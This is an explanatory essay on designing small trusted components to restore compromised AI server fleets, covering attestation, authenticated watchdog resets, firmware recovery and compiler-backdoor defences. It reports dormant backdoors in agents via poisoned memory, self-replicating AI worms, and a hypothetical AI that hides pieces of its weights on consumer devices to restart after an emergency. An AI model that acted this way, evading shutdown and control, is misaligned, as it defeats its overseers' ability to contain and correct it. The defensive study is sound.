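# Minimal trusted cores for recovering AI systems after widespread compromise

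## What a minimal trusted core is for

A minimal trusted core is a small component that an operator can use to restart and restore a much larger set of computers after an attack or failure has corrupted them. The operator keeps the core separate from those computers and checks it in advance. The term is not an established one. Its ideas come from trusted computing (techniques that let a machine give evidence of what software it is running), fault tolerance, software supply chains and, more recently, machine-learning security. For AI systems, the larger set, or fleet, includes machines and services, along with the models and agents that run on them. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands or send messages.

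Suppose a company runs AI agents on two thousand servers and finds one server sending files to an unknown address. The intruder has an administrator's password that works on every server. The company's malware scanner, logging system and backup software all run on the servers under suspicion.

A clean scan is weak evidence that a machine is safe, because the scanner reads files through the operating system. An attacker who has altered the operating system can make it return the original bytes to the scanner and run different ones. A fresh scanner on a memory stick still calls the same operating system. Reinstalling the operating system goes further, but software built into the machine's chips starts the installer, and the attacker may have altered that too. An attacker with administrator access can also edit the logs, and the backup software may have been copying the attacker's changes for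 weeks.

After a clean scan, the odds that a server is compromised are the earlier odds multiplied by P(clean report | compromised) / P(clean report | intact). Suppose the operator starts at 60 per cent, an intact server passes the scan 99 per cent of the time, and a compromised one passes 95 per cent of the time because a competent attacker edits the results. A clean scan then lowers the operator's estimate only to 59 per cent. Repeating the scan adds little, because the same attacker edits every result. An alarm is still informative, since attackers do make mistakes, so inspection from inside can sometimes show that a machine is compromised, but it can't show that a machine is intact.

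Practitioners reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. *Respond and rebuild*, a page from a developer's course, advises replacing a server once an intruder has had full control of it, because the intruder may have left more than the malicious program that was found. Everything that goes into the new server has to come from a source the attacker could not have altered, such as the hosting provider's stock system image rather than a snapshot of the old machine.

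### Backups, switches and monitors

A core needs a known-good state, which is a stored version of the fleet that there is reason to believe predates or escaped the compromise. It must be able to store this version and make machines load it without relying on the fleet's own software.

A backup supplies only the data, and a machine still has to read it, check that it is the right copy and write it back. A compromised machine can interfere with any of those steps or delete the backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested this with attacks on the files where agents keep their own state. Backups within the agent's reach were good enough against ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only storage outside the agent's reach survived, and restoring from it produced byte-identical, working files after all eight attacks tested.

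A shutdown switch stops machines but does not repair them, so they start the same corrupted software when the power comes back. Stopping them is not simple either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies are trying layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. A monitor detects trouble but does not rebuild anything, and if it runs on the fleet, the attacker can edit it too.

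### Some terms from security and machine learning

When a computer turns on, its processor first runs firmware, which is software stored in chips on the circuit board rather than on the disk. The firmware prepares the memory and devices, then loads a small program called the bootloader. The bootloader loads the operating system, which starts everything else. Each stage of this boot sequence controls what runs next, so an attacker who controls the firmware can undo a repair to any later stage.

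A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An operator who recorded a program's hash last year can therefore check whether today's copy has changed by comparing 64 characters. A digital signature adds information about the file's origin. The holder of a secret key computes the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved these exact bytes, but the file may still be harmful, and the key may have been stolen.

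The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "this server is running the approved operating system", it includes the processor, the firmware, the program that compares the system's hash with a list of approved hashes, and anyone who can replace that list. Such checks form a chain, and the first component, which nothing earlier checks, is the root of trust. It is often code fixed permanently in a chip. Confidence in it has to come from outside the chain, for example from knowing who made the chip and how.

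Attestation is signed evidence from a machine about which software it is running. Commonly, each boot stage computes the hash of the next component c before running it and passes the result to a security chip. The chip holds a running value r and replaces it with H(r ‖ H(c)), the hash of the old value joined to the component's hash. Software that loads later can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. A second computer then sends a random number, the chip signs r together with that number, and the second computer compares r with the value it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier signed answer. This kind of attestation covers what loaded at startup, but it does not show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into it since.

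Machine learning adds two complications. The first is that a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can work out that behaviour by reading the weights the way a programmer reads source code. A hash can confirm that a weights file is the one stored last year, but not that last year's file was safe. The second is that the weights are only part of an agent, so an agent with clean weights can still be compromised through a poisoned memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which studies dormant compromises that a trigger activates, recommends that after such an event investigators hash startup prompts, identity files, plugins, memory databases, search indexes and summaries of past work, among other things.

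### The core's jobs, in order

The same paper comes closest to describing what a core should do. Its sequence of steps is meant for incident responders and doesn't specify a device, but it translates fairly easily into five jobs for a core.

1. Seize control. The core forces machines into a state in which its own instructions determine what runs, if necessary with a reset trigger, a mechanism that restarts a machine into recovery code even when its current software resists. The paper's opening moves are to revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. All of these work before anyone knows where the malicious component is.
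2. Know what is good. The core compares hashes of every part of the system with records that predate the compromise and that the attacker could not reach.
3. Rebuild. It replaces each part that can change from an independently protected source.
4. Keep the attacker out. Stolen passwords need replacing and the original flaw needs repair. Restored agents must also not copy their state back from agents that nobody has restored yet.
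5. Hand authority back. Restored systems first pass trials, and then regain network access and the power to send messages a little at a time.

The order matters because an attacker who still controls a machine can overwrite whatever the core writes to it, and one who has the old password can get back into a rebuilt machine within minutes if the password still works. Responders already do parts of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced credentials after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company still had most of its tools and staff, which may not be true when a core is needed.

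### Why the core should be small

Any line of code in the core could contain a flaw, and the core has to work when nothing trustworthy is left to repair it. If flaws occurred at random, with an average of one per ten thousand lines, a program of ten thousand lines would have about a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of containing none. For a million lines, the chance would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Real flaws are not spread so evenly, but a smaller core is still more likely to be free of them. It is also easier to check, since a few people can read ten thousand lines closely.

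*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a practitioner's blog post, traces this principle to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who called it economy of mechanism. The post takes up an argument by the security engineer Dino Dai Zovi that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Dai Zovi assumes this multiplier rather than measuring it, but unnecessary code would still become more of a liability if the multiplier were much smaller.

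A small program can restore exactly what someone stored, but it can't judge which changes to keep. In the main set of agent recovery trials in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, every successful restoration also erased the one legitimate change the testers had made since the backup. Keeping that change would have required telling it apart from the attacker's changes. The analysis of latent compromise sensibly recommends rebuilding an agent's memories from records that show where each one came from, but this is far more work than copying a database. A small core also can't diagnose an unfamiliar flaw, so when it reinstalls last month's software, it also reinstalls the vulnerability the attacker used. A trained model inside the core might supply the missing judgement, but someone would then have to show that the model hasn't been compromised.

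### How likely is widespread compromise?

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, contains the most careful published estimate of damage. It models attacks by worms that spread between machines on their own and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The model divides the risk into how many actors could launch such a worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage would follow. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle for attackers is getting an "elite exploit", a method of breaking into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker high privileges.

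The damage figures are based mainly on two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency no more than a few months earlier. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and roughly $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure relies on a single academic study, which added $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms to $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. The estimate could be too low because the study left out Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred, or too high because it may have counted sales that went to competitors.

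Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry stopped encrypting machines if a certain web address was live, and a researcher happened to register the address about seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions released in 2017 would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They give the most weight to scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, which run from $85 billion to $193 billion. They reject a naive extrapolation that reaches trillions of dollars within half a day if the address is never registered, because defenders would have unplugged machines and a firm that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. For a major worm today, against better defences, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

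The breakdown of the Lloyd's figures bears directly on recovery. In the mildest scenario, cleaning up machines accounts for $8 billion of the $85 billion, while lost production and consumption account for $50 billion. If that is even roughly right, the speed of restoration matters far more than its price. (Halstead and Righetti could not tell what Lloyd's estimates of the interruption rested on.)

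AI could help attackers overcome this obstacle. A pilot survey asked experts and forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave, so I would not rely on the size of that increase. However, the survey predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the respondents' timelines conservative.

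These worms destroy data in plain view, so the model is more informative about the scale of a compromise than about its concealment. NotPetya entered the shipping company Maersk through one computer in its Ukrainian office and nearly wiped all of the company's data. A single backup domain controller, a server that holds a network's accounts and permissions, survived in Ghana because a blackout had cut it off shortly before the worm arrived. Maersk's recovery therefore depended on luck, whereas a core would be disconnected by design.

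More recent experiments suggest that patching will do less to stop such worms. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported in June that a team led by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto had built a prototype AI worm. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Papernot explains that an older worm exploited a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws protected a device. An AI worm can tailor its attack to each device, and a reused password works as well as a software bug.

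Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 tested whether a worm could carry its own model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a very large model, GLM-5.2, spread across all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. But the researchers had deliberately left an entry point open, and GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each target. No small model completed the whole sequence alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) adds that nobody has independently verified the work, and that such a worm would have no central switch that could shut it down.

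### Existing plans for recovery

RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have published frameworks for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on them and separates containment, which cuts a system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralisation allows the threat to resume. His example is an AI system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, with a small program that restarts it once news reports suggest the emergency is over. This scenario is speculative, but a conventional attacker's dormant foothold poses the same problem.

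Gruetzemacher's main hope is resilience, in two forms. The first aims to keep recovery possible. Robots would need periodic cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure, enforced in hardware, and power stations would keep a physical shutdown mechanism that no cyberattack could bypass. The second prepares food, medicine and power supplies for an emergency shutdown, so that officials would dare to order one. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* proposes something similar to the first form, with safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not overcome. The weak point is implementation. For example, the program that compares hashes may have a bug even if the hash function is sound.

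Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centres might benefit from safe modes they could boot into after an incident. Such a mode is close to a minimal trusted core, but he gives no technical design. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* focuses on coordination between agencies and companies, and mentions rebuilding networks only as one task for a proposed operations centre.

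There is also little technical literature on recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the work it covered, two of which concerned recovery. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that developers should specify recovery when they deploy an agent system rather than improvise it after an incident. *DASH* (2025) goes further than most, with a design for a small team of people, ground vehicles and AI agents. When it receives an encrypted command, a hardware module reinstalls a compromised vehicle's software, and signatures confirm the result. Operators retrain compromised agents on trusted data, and standby units take over in the meantime. The design assumes that the trusted data, verified software and standby units are all still available.

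No published design appears to cover all five jobs for a large AI fleet. Such a design has to combine parts that different fields developed for their own purposes: reset hardware and attestation from trusted computing, ordered restarts from fault tolerance, build checks from work on software supply chains, and tests for hidden behaviour from machine-learning security.

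## Taking back control of a compromised machine

An operator who suspects that a server is compromised can order it to restart and reinstall its software. But the operating system normally carries out that order, so an attacker who controls the operating system can ignore it. Traditionally, the operator sends a technician to cut the power and start the machine from a clean disk. At 15 minutes per machine, two thousand servers would take 500 hours of work. A trusted core needs to do the same job remotely, without help from the operating system.

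*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) named and defined this ability. An operator's server "dominates" a device if it can force the device, within a bounded time, to run any code the server chooses, whereas attestation only lets the server find out what the device is running. The paper's system, CIDER, is meant for small networked computers in, for example, traffic lights and lifts, which are numerous, nearly identical and often far from a technician.

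CIDER needs a reset trigger, which forces the restart, and a "gated boot", a startup procedure that runs only software approved by the operator's server. The core therefore has a small part on every machine and a central part, the server, which stores approved software and signs messages. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the machine's ordinary software but can't touch the hardware, and that the server is secure.

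### From restart to repaired system

A restart stops whatever the attacker was running, so who controls the machine afterward depends on which code runs next. The simplest version of CIDER proceeds as follows.

1. Early-boot code that the attacker could not modify runs first. It reads a secret unique to the machine, derives signing keys from it, and makes the secret unreadable until the next restart.
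2. This code hashes the installed system and sends the server a signed message containing the hash and a fresh random number.
3. If the server approves the hash, it returns a signed confirmation. Otherwise it names a repair, which the early-boot code downloads and writes over the old system.
4. The early-boot code write-protects its own storage and starts the timer that will force the next restart.
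5. The main system starts.

When a system has the wrong hash, gated boot replaces it and continues booting, whereas ordinary secure boot does not start the system, leaving the machine out of service until somebody repairs it.

The protections in steps 1 and 4 rely on latches, which are hardware locks that software can close but only a restart can open. Even an attacker with the highest privileges can't open one without a restart, which returns control to the early-boot code. Trusted and untrusted code never run at the same time on the main processor. This avoids a common weakness of designs that run them side by side, in which processor flaws have let one program read another's secrets.

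Asking the server for approval at every start adds seconds and makes every start depend on the network. In the full design, the main system instead fetches a signed boot pass in advance, during normal operation. The pass contains a random number from the current start, so it works only for the next one. If there is no valid pass, the early-boot code launches a separate recovery program, which gets a pass or a repair from the server, stores it and restarts the machine. Because this program contains CIDER's network code, the part most exposed to attack, the early-boot code treats it as untrusted and closes the latches before launching it.

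### The authenticated watchdog timer

An ordinary watchdog timer restarts a computer that has crashed, which it detects when software stops sending it regular signals. Malware can send those signals too, so Xu and colleagues designed an authenticated watchdog timer, which postpones the restart only if it receives a fresh permit signed by the operator's server.

At startup, the early-boot code gives the timer an initial period T and the server's public key. Nothing can change these or stop the timer until the next restart. A countdown c starts at T seconds, and the timer forces a restart when c reaches zero. To postpone the restart, the main system gets a random number n from the timer and sends it to the server with an attestation of its software. If the server approves, it returns a permit containing n, an extension of d seconds, and a signature over both. The timer checks n and the signature,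 then adds d to c.

Compromised software can relay these messages, but it can't produce a valid permit without the server's secret key. Changing d invalidates the signature, and an old permit contains the wrong n. To recover the machine, the operator stops issuing permits. This works even if the attacker has cut the machine off from the network, because no command has to reach it.

Healthy software can read the countdown, so it can save its work and restart at a convenient moment. On an AI server, for example, a training job could save a checkpoint before the restart.

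Because each permit adds time, the server must also limit how much time a machine can accumulate. Otherwise an undetected attacker could collect a hundred one-hour permits and keep the machine for four more days after being discovered. A timer that resets to a fixed value with each new permit would avoid this.

### How long recovery takes

If the compromised system has no boot pass, the longest possible recovery time is

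remaining permit time + restarts + download + installation.

If a server received a one-hour permit just before the operator stopped issuing them, recovering it would take about 75 minutes, including 60 spent waiting for the permit to expire. CIDER's repair procedure restarts the machine four times: to regain control, install the downloaded repair, fetch a boot pass, and start the repaired system. Allowing three minutes per restart, because servers can be slow to start, this adds 12 minutes. A 20-gigabyte system image takes 2 minutes 40 seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second, and 40 seconds to write at 500 megabytes per second.

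Regaining control takes longer if the compromised system obtained and stored a boot pass before the operator noticed the attack. The first forced restart then leads back into the compromised system, and the timer begins a new initial period, T. With T also set to one hour, the worst-case time rises to about 138 minutes. Xu and colleagues suggest compensating with a shorter timer period. Setting T to ten minutes reduces the worst case to about 88 minutes, but a healthy machine then has only ten minutes after starting to get its first permit.

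Restoring many machines at once also slows the downloads. Two thousand servers would need 40 terabytes in total, which takes 53 minutes over a shared 100-gigabit link. Keeping a clean image on each machine behind a latch would avoid most of this delay, provided the image did not contain the flaw the attacker used.

### When an attacker blocks the permits

Short permits speed up recovery but make the fleet more dependent on the permit server. Suppose each machine tops up its countdown to one hour every 15 minutes. It always has at least 45 minutes left, so an outage shorter than that does no harm. If the outage lasts longer, healthy machines begin to restart, and within an hour every machine has restarted. An attacker could therefore stop the whole fleet without breaking into any machine, by flooding the permit server or cutting its connection. An operator's configuration mistake could do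 the same.

Blocking permits does not help the attacker keep control, because the compromised machines run out of permits too. The design gives up availability to preserve control. That is probably acceptable for a training cluster, which can wait, but much less so for a system that dispatches ambulances.

For machines that must keep working, Xu and colleagues propose a safe mode, a write-protected system image that does the device's offline work with the network turned off. A lift, for example, could keep running without remote diagnostics. An AI server that answers requests over a network has little offline work, so it would mostly sit idle in safe mode until the permit server returned.

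CIDER also assumes that network operators can eventually end a blocking attack. The paper cites a finding by the security company Symantec that fewer than 1 per cent of network-level flooding attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. This evidence is old and has little bearing on an attacker who already controls a data centre's own switches. Several permit servers and a separate network for permits would help more, but every extra server that can sign permits gives an attacker another place to steal the key.

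If the recovery program's network code has a flaw, an attacker could also break into that program after every restart and prevent the repair from arriving. CIDER gives the program a much shorter timer, of seconds to minutes, and relies on the internet provider to filter out the attack until the repair arrives.

### Two working prototypes

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards costing about $240, $35 and $15. None had an authenticated watchdog timer, so they added one on a separate board, using a processor that costs less than $3. In total, CIDER has about 23,000 lines of code on the device, too many for a few people to check easily by hand. Much of it is storage drivers, network code and hardware setup, which a device needs to repair itself.

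They defend this size by arguing that a bug is exploitable only if an attacker can influence the conditions in which the code runs. Most of CIDER's drivers run just after a restart, in nearly the same conditions every time. Data that an attacker could have altered first goes through a signature check, which uses a cryptographic library that has been mathematically proven correct. The argument is persuasive as long as a restart returns every component to a clean state.

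Two of the boards did not do this properly. On the $240 board, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which would have opened the chip's write latch while the attacker's code was still running. CIDER therefore needed an extra lock with a secret code. On the $35 board, a Raspberry Pi module, the latch stayed closed even after a restart because the storage chip's reset pin was not connected to any reset signal, so the researchers soldered on a wire to connect it.

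Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020), in *The Lazarus Effect*, set out to solve three problems that CIDER and similar designs had left open.

Cheap chips rarely have latchable storage, and an external timer can be as complex as the chip it protects. The Lazarus system instead imitates both the latches and the authenticated timer with software in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor whose code and memory the main system can't access. The chip's ordinary watchdog can count only a few minutes, so the trusted software keeps renewing it until a longer permit expires. This design requires some trusted code to run alongside untrusted code, but the trusted code holds no secrets that could leak.

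An attacker might also disable a device permanently. Malware could put the chip into a sleep state in which the timer's clock stops, or wear out its flash memory with repeated writes. Lazarus routes the main system's access to the power controls, flash controller and watchdog through trusted code, which blocks dangerous sleep states and limits the number of writes.

The third was repairing the recovery code itself. Both systems identify a device with keys derived from its secret. Under the industry standard, these keys also depend on the hash of the early-boot code, so the server no longer recognises the device after that code is updated. Lazarus adds a second secret that survives updates and lets the device prove that it is the same machine running the new version.

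The Lazarus prototype runs on a 96 MHz processor and uses about 14 per cent of its flash memory. Its main trusted functions total just under 5,000 lines of code, excluding the cryptographic and hardware libraries. The table gives startup times in seconds and the slowdown when the device fetches a new permit every minute.

| System | With boot pass | Fetching a pass | Installing a repair | Slowdown |
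|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, $240 board | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 | 0.28% |
| CIDER, $35 board | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 | 0.32% |
| CIDER, $15 board | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 | 0.64% |
| Lazarus | 1.45 | 3.39 | 15.7 | 0.80% |

With hourly permits, the slowdown for Lazarus falls to 0.01 per cent, so running such a system has a negligible effect on performance. The repair times are a weaker guide to servers because the repairs were tiny, at 4 kilobytes for CIDER and 58 for Lazarus. These times also leave out the wait for the last permit to expire.

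Lazarus has a weakness that matters more in larger machines. The prototype assumes that its Wi-Fi chip, a small computer with its own firmware, is uncompromised, although attackers have compromised this type of chip before. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the chip might let an attacker overwrite its firmware and cut the device off from its server.

### Detecting the attack while the machine runs

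Withholding permits helps only once the operator knows something is wrong, and both CIDER and Lazarus leave detection to other tools. Startup attestation doesn't detect an attacker who takes over a running program without changing its files, so the server keeps issuing permits.

Control-flow attestation records the order in which a program's instructions run. Programs constantly jump from one instruction to another, and an attack that hijacks a program usually causes a jump its programmer never intended. Earlier systems logged the jumps but relied on the device to send the log to a server. A compromised device could withhold it, and the server would then know that something was wrong but not which flaw to repair.

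*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) closed this gap by adding hardware to a very small processor. The hardware writes the log to memory that no software can modify, ensures that the server receives it, and lets the server order a repair. This fails if an attacker can jam the network indefinitely, but the device can be set to halt in that case.

*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) achieved much the same on an existing type of chip, using a trusted execution environment like the one in Lazarus. The monitored program pauses when a timer expires, the log fills up, or the program finishes. Trusted code then sends the server a signed log and resends it until the server replies. The server can let the program continue or order a repair, which might wipe the device's memory, replace its software or shut the device down.

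For a core, this would mean a compromised program could run only until the next report, rather than until its permit expired. The log could also show which flaw the attacker used, so the operator doesn't reinstall it.

TRACES monitors one program at a time on a single-core chip with no operating system, and would be hard to scale up. If one core of a server processor made half a billion jumps a second and each took eight bytes to record, the log would grow by 4 gigabytes a second. An AI agent that follows a malicious instruction in its memory may also run the same code as an uncompromised one, in which case the log would look normal. The method seems better suited to small, critical programs, such as parts of the trusted core.

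### Firmware that survives a reinstall

An AI server contains many smaller computers, each with its own firmware, and reinstalling the operating system leaves most of that firmware untouched. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses this problem in its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, published as a draft in 2017 and finalized in 2018. The draft sets out three principles and covers management controllers, graphics processors, network cards, disks, power supplies and even some fans.

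- *Protection* keeps firmware and critical data intact, for example by accepting only updates with a valid signature. Critical data includes settings that affect security, such as the order in which a machine tries its startup disks.
- *Detection* identifies firmware or critical data that has been corrupted.
- *Recovery* restores both to a sound state, either after detection or when an authorised mechanism forces it.

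Recovery in this sense doesn't cover the operating system or users' files, so it would come before a procedure like CIDER's rather than replace it. According to the draft, attackers may also be able to make harmful changes to settings through the proper interfaces, where each change looks valid.

The management controller is an obvious but risky place to put a reset trigger in a data centre. This separate processor, often with its own network connection, lets administrators restart a server and install software whatever state the operating system is in. Xu and colleagues note that such controllers depend on a large amount of trusted software. An attacker who takes over the controller can restart the server, or refuse to when the operator asks. Restarting the server doesn't remove the attacker from the controller, which normally stays powered when the main processor restarts. A safer design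 would put the authenticated timer on a simpler chip that can cut power to the whole board, and would also protect the controller's startup code.

If accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation for AI models, are compromised and keep running while the main processor restarts, they could alter the early-boot code in memory while that code is checking the system. CIDER therefore requires any device that can write directly to main memory, or restart the main processor, to restart whenever the main processor does. An AI server may hold eight accelerators and several network cards with this kind of access. Modern processors can restrict which memory each device may reach, but the early-boot code has to set up those restrictions before a device can interfere. According to NIST's draft, a graphics processor may also supply firmware that the main processor runs during startup, which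 gives an attacker another way to compromise the boot sequence.

A compromised network card can block a signed repair, much like the Wi-Fi chip in Lazarus, though it can't forge one. It might also write directly to main memory. The core would need either another route to the machine, such as the management controller's own connection, or a clean image already stored on the machine.

One timer and one piece of early-boot code are therefore unlikely to be enough for an AI server. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* similarly notes that in ordinary computers, a disk controller and the machine it serves may each need an independent chain of trust for recovery.

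Recent guidance offers little detail on how to do this. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* (2026) applies NIST's principles to startup firmware and management controllers, and recommends cryptographic checks and secured storage. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for hardware roots of trust, has only "TBD" under its headings for the resiliency of the root of trust and of connected devices. CIDER and Lazarus have shown that remote recovery works on small boards, but neither project tested a server with accelerators. If an operator suspects a card's firmware and has no independent way to rewrite it, the safest option is to replace the card.

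## Making sure the core's code matches its source

Forcing a machine to run the operator's recovery code is useful only if that code does what the operator expects. People write and review software as text, called source code. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions the processor can run. Reviewing the source therefore shows what the binary does only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

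*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack on compilers that leaves no trace in any source code, including the compiler's own. The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the source of the next.

He began with a harmless example. In the C language, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add support for `\v` to a compiler, a programmer first writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means 11, and compiles that source. The new binary can translate `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the binary that compiled it. An attacker can pass on malicious code in the same way.

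1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone who reads the compiler's source at this point will notice.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the resulting binary. This is possible because a program can contain everything needed to produce a complete copy of itself.
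3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source. Whenever someone recompiles the clean source, the installed binary puts them back.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, by David A. Wheeler, collects later accounts of Thompson's experiment. Thompson put the corrupted compiler into use but never released it to outsiders. A bug made it one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying code, but Thompson is not sure they ever realised what they had found.

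Other build tools can carry the same kind of attack, which an operator who checked only the compiler would miss. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, corrupted `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, builds all its software from a starting set of about twenty ready-made programs, including `strip`. Although the source was clean, the corruption spread to each new copy of `strip` and then to almost every binary in a complete graphical installer, without causing any build to fail. Thompson's attack may stop spreading if the compiler's source changes so much that the hidden code no longer recognises it, but this attack doesn't depend on reading source code.

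### Why this matters more after a compromise

If the operator built the core before the attack, its binary should still match its recorded hash. But somebody has to change the source to fix the flaw the attacker used, then recompile it. The new binary will have no recorded hash to check it against.

The machines that would normally compile the fix belong to the compromised fleet. If the attacker has corrupted the compiler on those machines, the operator could review a correct fix, compile it into a corrupted binary, sign that binary and have the core install it on all two thousand servers. Recompiling the compiler from clean source would not help, because the corrupted compiler would also compile the new one.

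Attackers do target build tools. In 2015, according to Wheeler, they persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. That attack was simpler than Thompson's, because developers could end it by installing the genuine Xcode.

### Reproducible builds

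The simplest defence is to compile the same source on several machines and compare the results. This requires a reproducible build, which produces a bit-for-bit identical binary whenever the source and tools are the same. If an attacker has altered one build machine, its binary will differ from the others.

Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) lists timestamps, user names, host machine details and randomness among the causes. Builders can remove most timestamp differences by setting a fixed date, which compilers such as GCC and Clang then use instead of the clock.

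Independent verifiers can test which of a software distributor's packages are reproducible (*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, 2025). An operator therefore does not have to rely on the distributor's claims.

A high pass rate is less reassuring when every package in a core has to pass. If 95 per cent of a distribution's packages are reproducible, the chance that ten packages picked at random are all reproducible is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For fifty packages, it is about 8 per cent. Designers can choose packages that pass and repair those that don't, but this is much less work for ten packages than for fifty.

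Reproducible builds can also stop being reproducible over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) rebuilt 18,904 old app versions that had once passed the tests of F-Droid, an Android app store that compiles apps from source. The share of newly published apps that are reproducible has risen over the years, but old versions become harder to rebuild as build environments change. An operator should therefore store the exact build tools alongside the core's source. This seems practical because *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) cites earlier work in which Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, reliably recreated past build environments.

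But storing the tools does not show that they are clean. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) points out that most reproducible builds use a build environment from the provider they are supposed to check. If that environment includes a corrupted compiler, the build reproduces a malicious binary, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) observes, and a hundred independent builders could all get the same hash.

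### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer briefly suggested the idea, and Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation that includes a formal proof.

A is the suspect compiler, s is its source, and T is the second compiler. The notation c(s, X) means the binary produced by compiling s with compiler X. In the simplest case, A's makers produced it by compiling s with an earlier binary of the same compiler, which was also compiled from s. The check has three steps.

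1. Compile the source with the second compiler: B₁ = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source with the result: B₂ = c(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely translate a large program into the same instructions. But B₁ is a translation of s, so it should *behave* as s specifies, and so should a clean A. The two should therefore produce the same output from the same input.

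Suppose compiler A is written to emit the instruction `INC` for adding one to a number, whereas T emits `ADD 1`. A's own source contains one such addition, to count lines.

| Binary | Compiled by | Instruction in its line counter | Instruction it writes for others | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | T | `ADD 1` | `INC` | No |
| B₂ | B₁ | `INC` | `INC` | No |
| A, if clean | Earlier clean A | `INC` | `INC` | No |
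| A, if corrupted | Earlier corrupted A | `INC` | `INC` | Yes |

B₂ matches the clean A and differs from the corrupted one. Compiling s with A alone would not reveal the difference, because a corrupted A reproduces itself exactly.

The method relies on several assumptions.

- The compiler that s describes is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output every time it compiles s with the same settings. T does not have to be deterministic.
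- T can compile s correctly.
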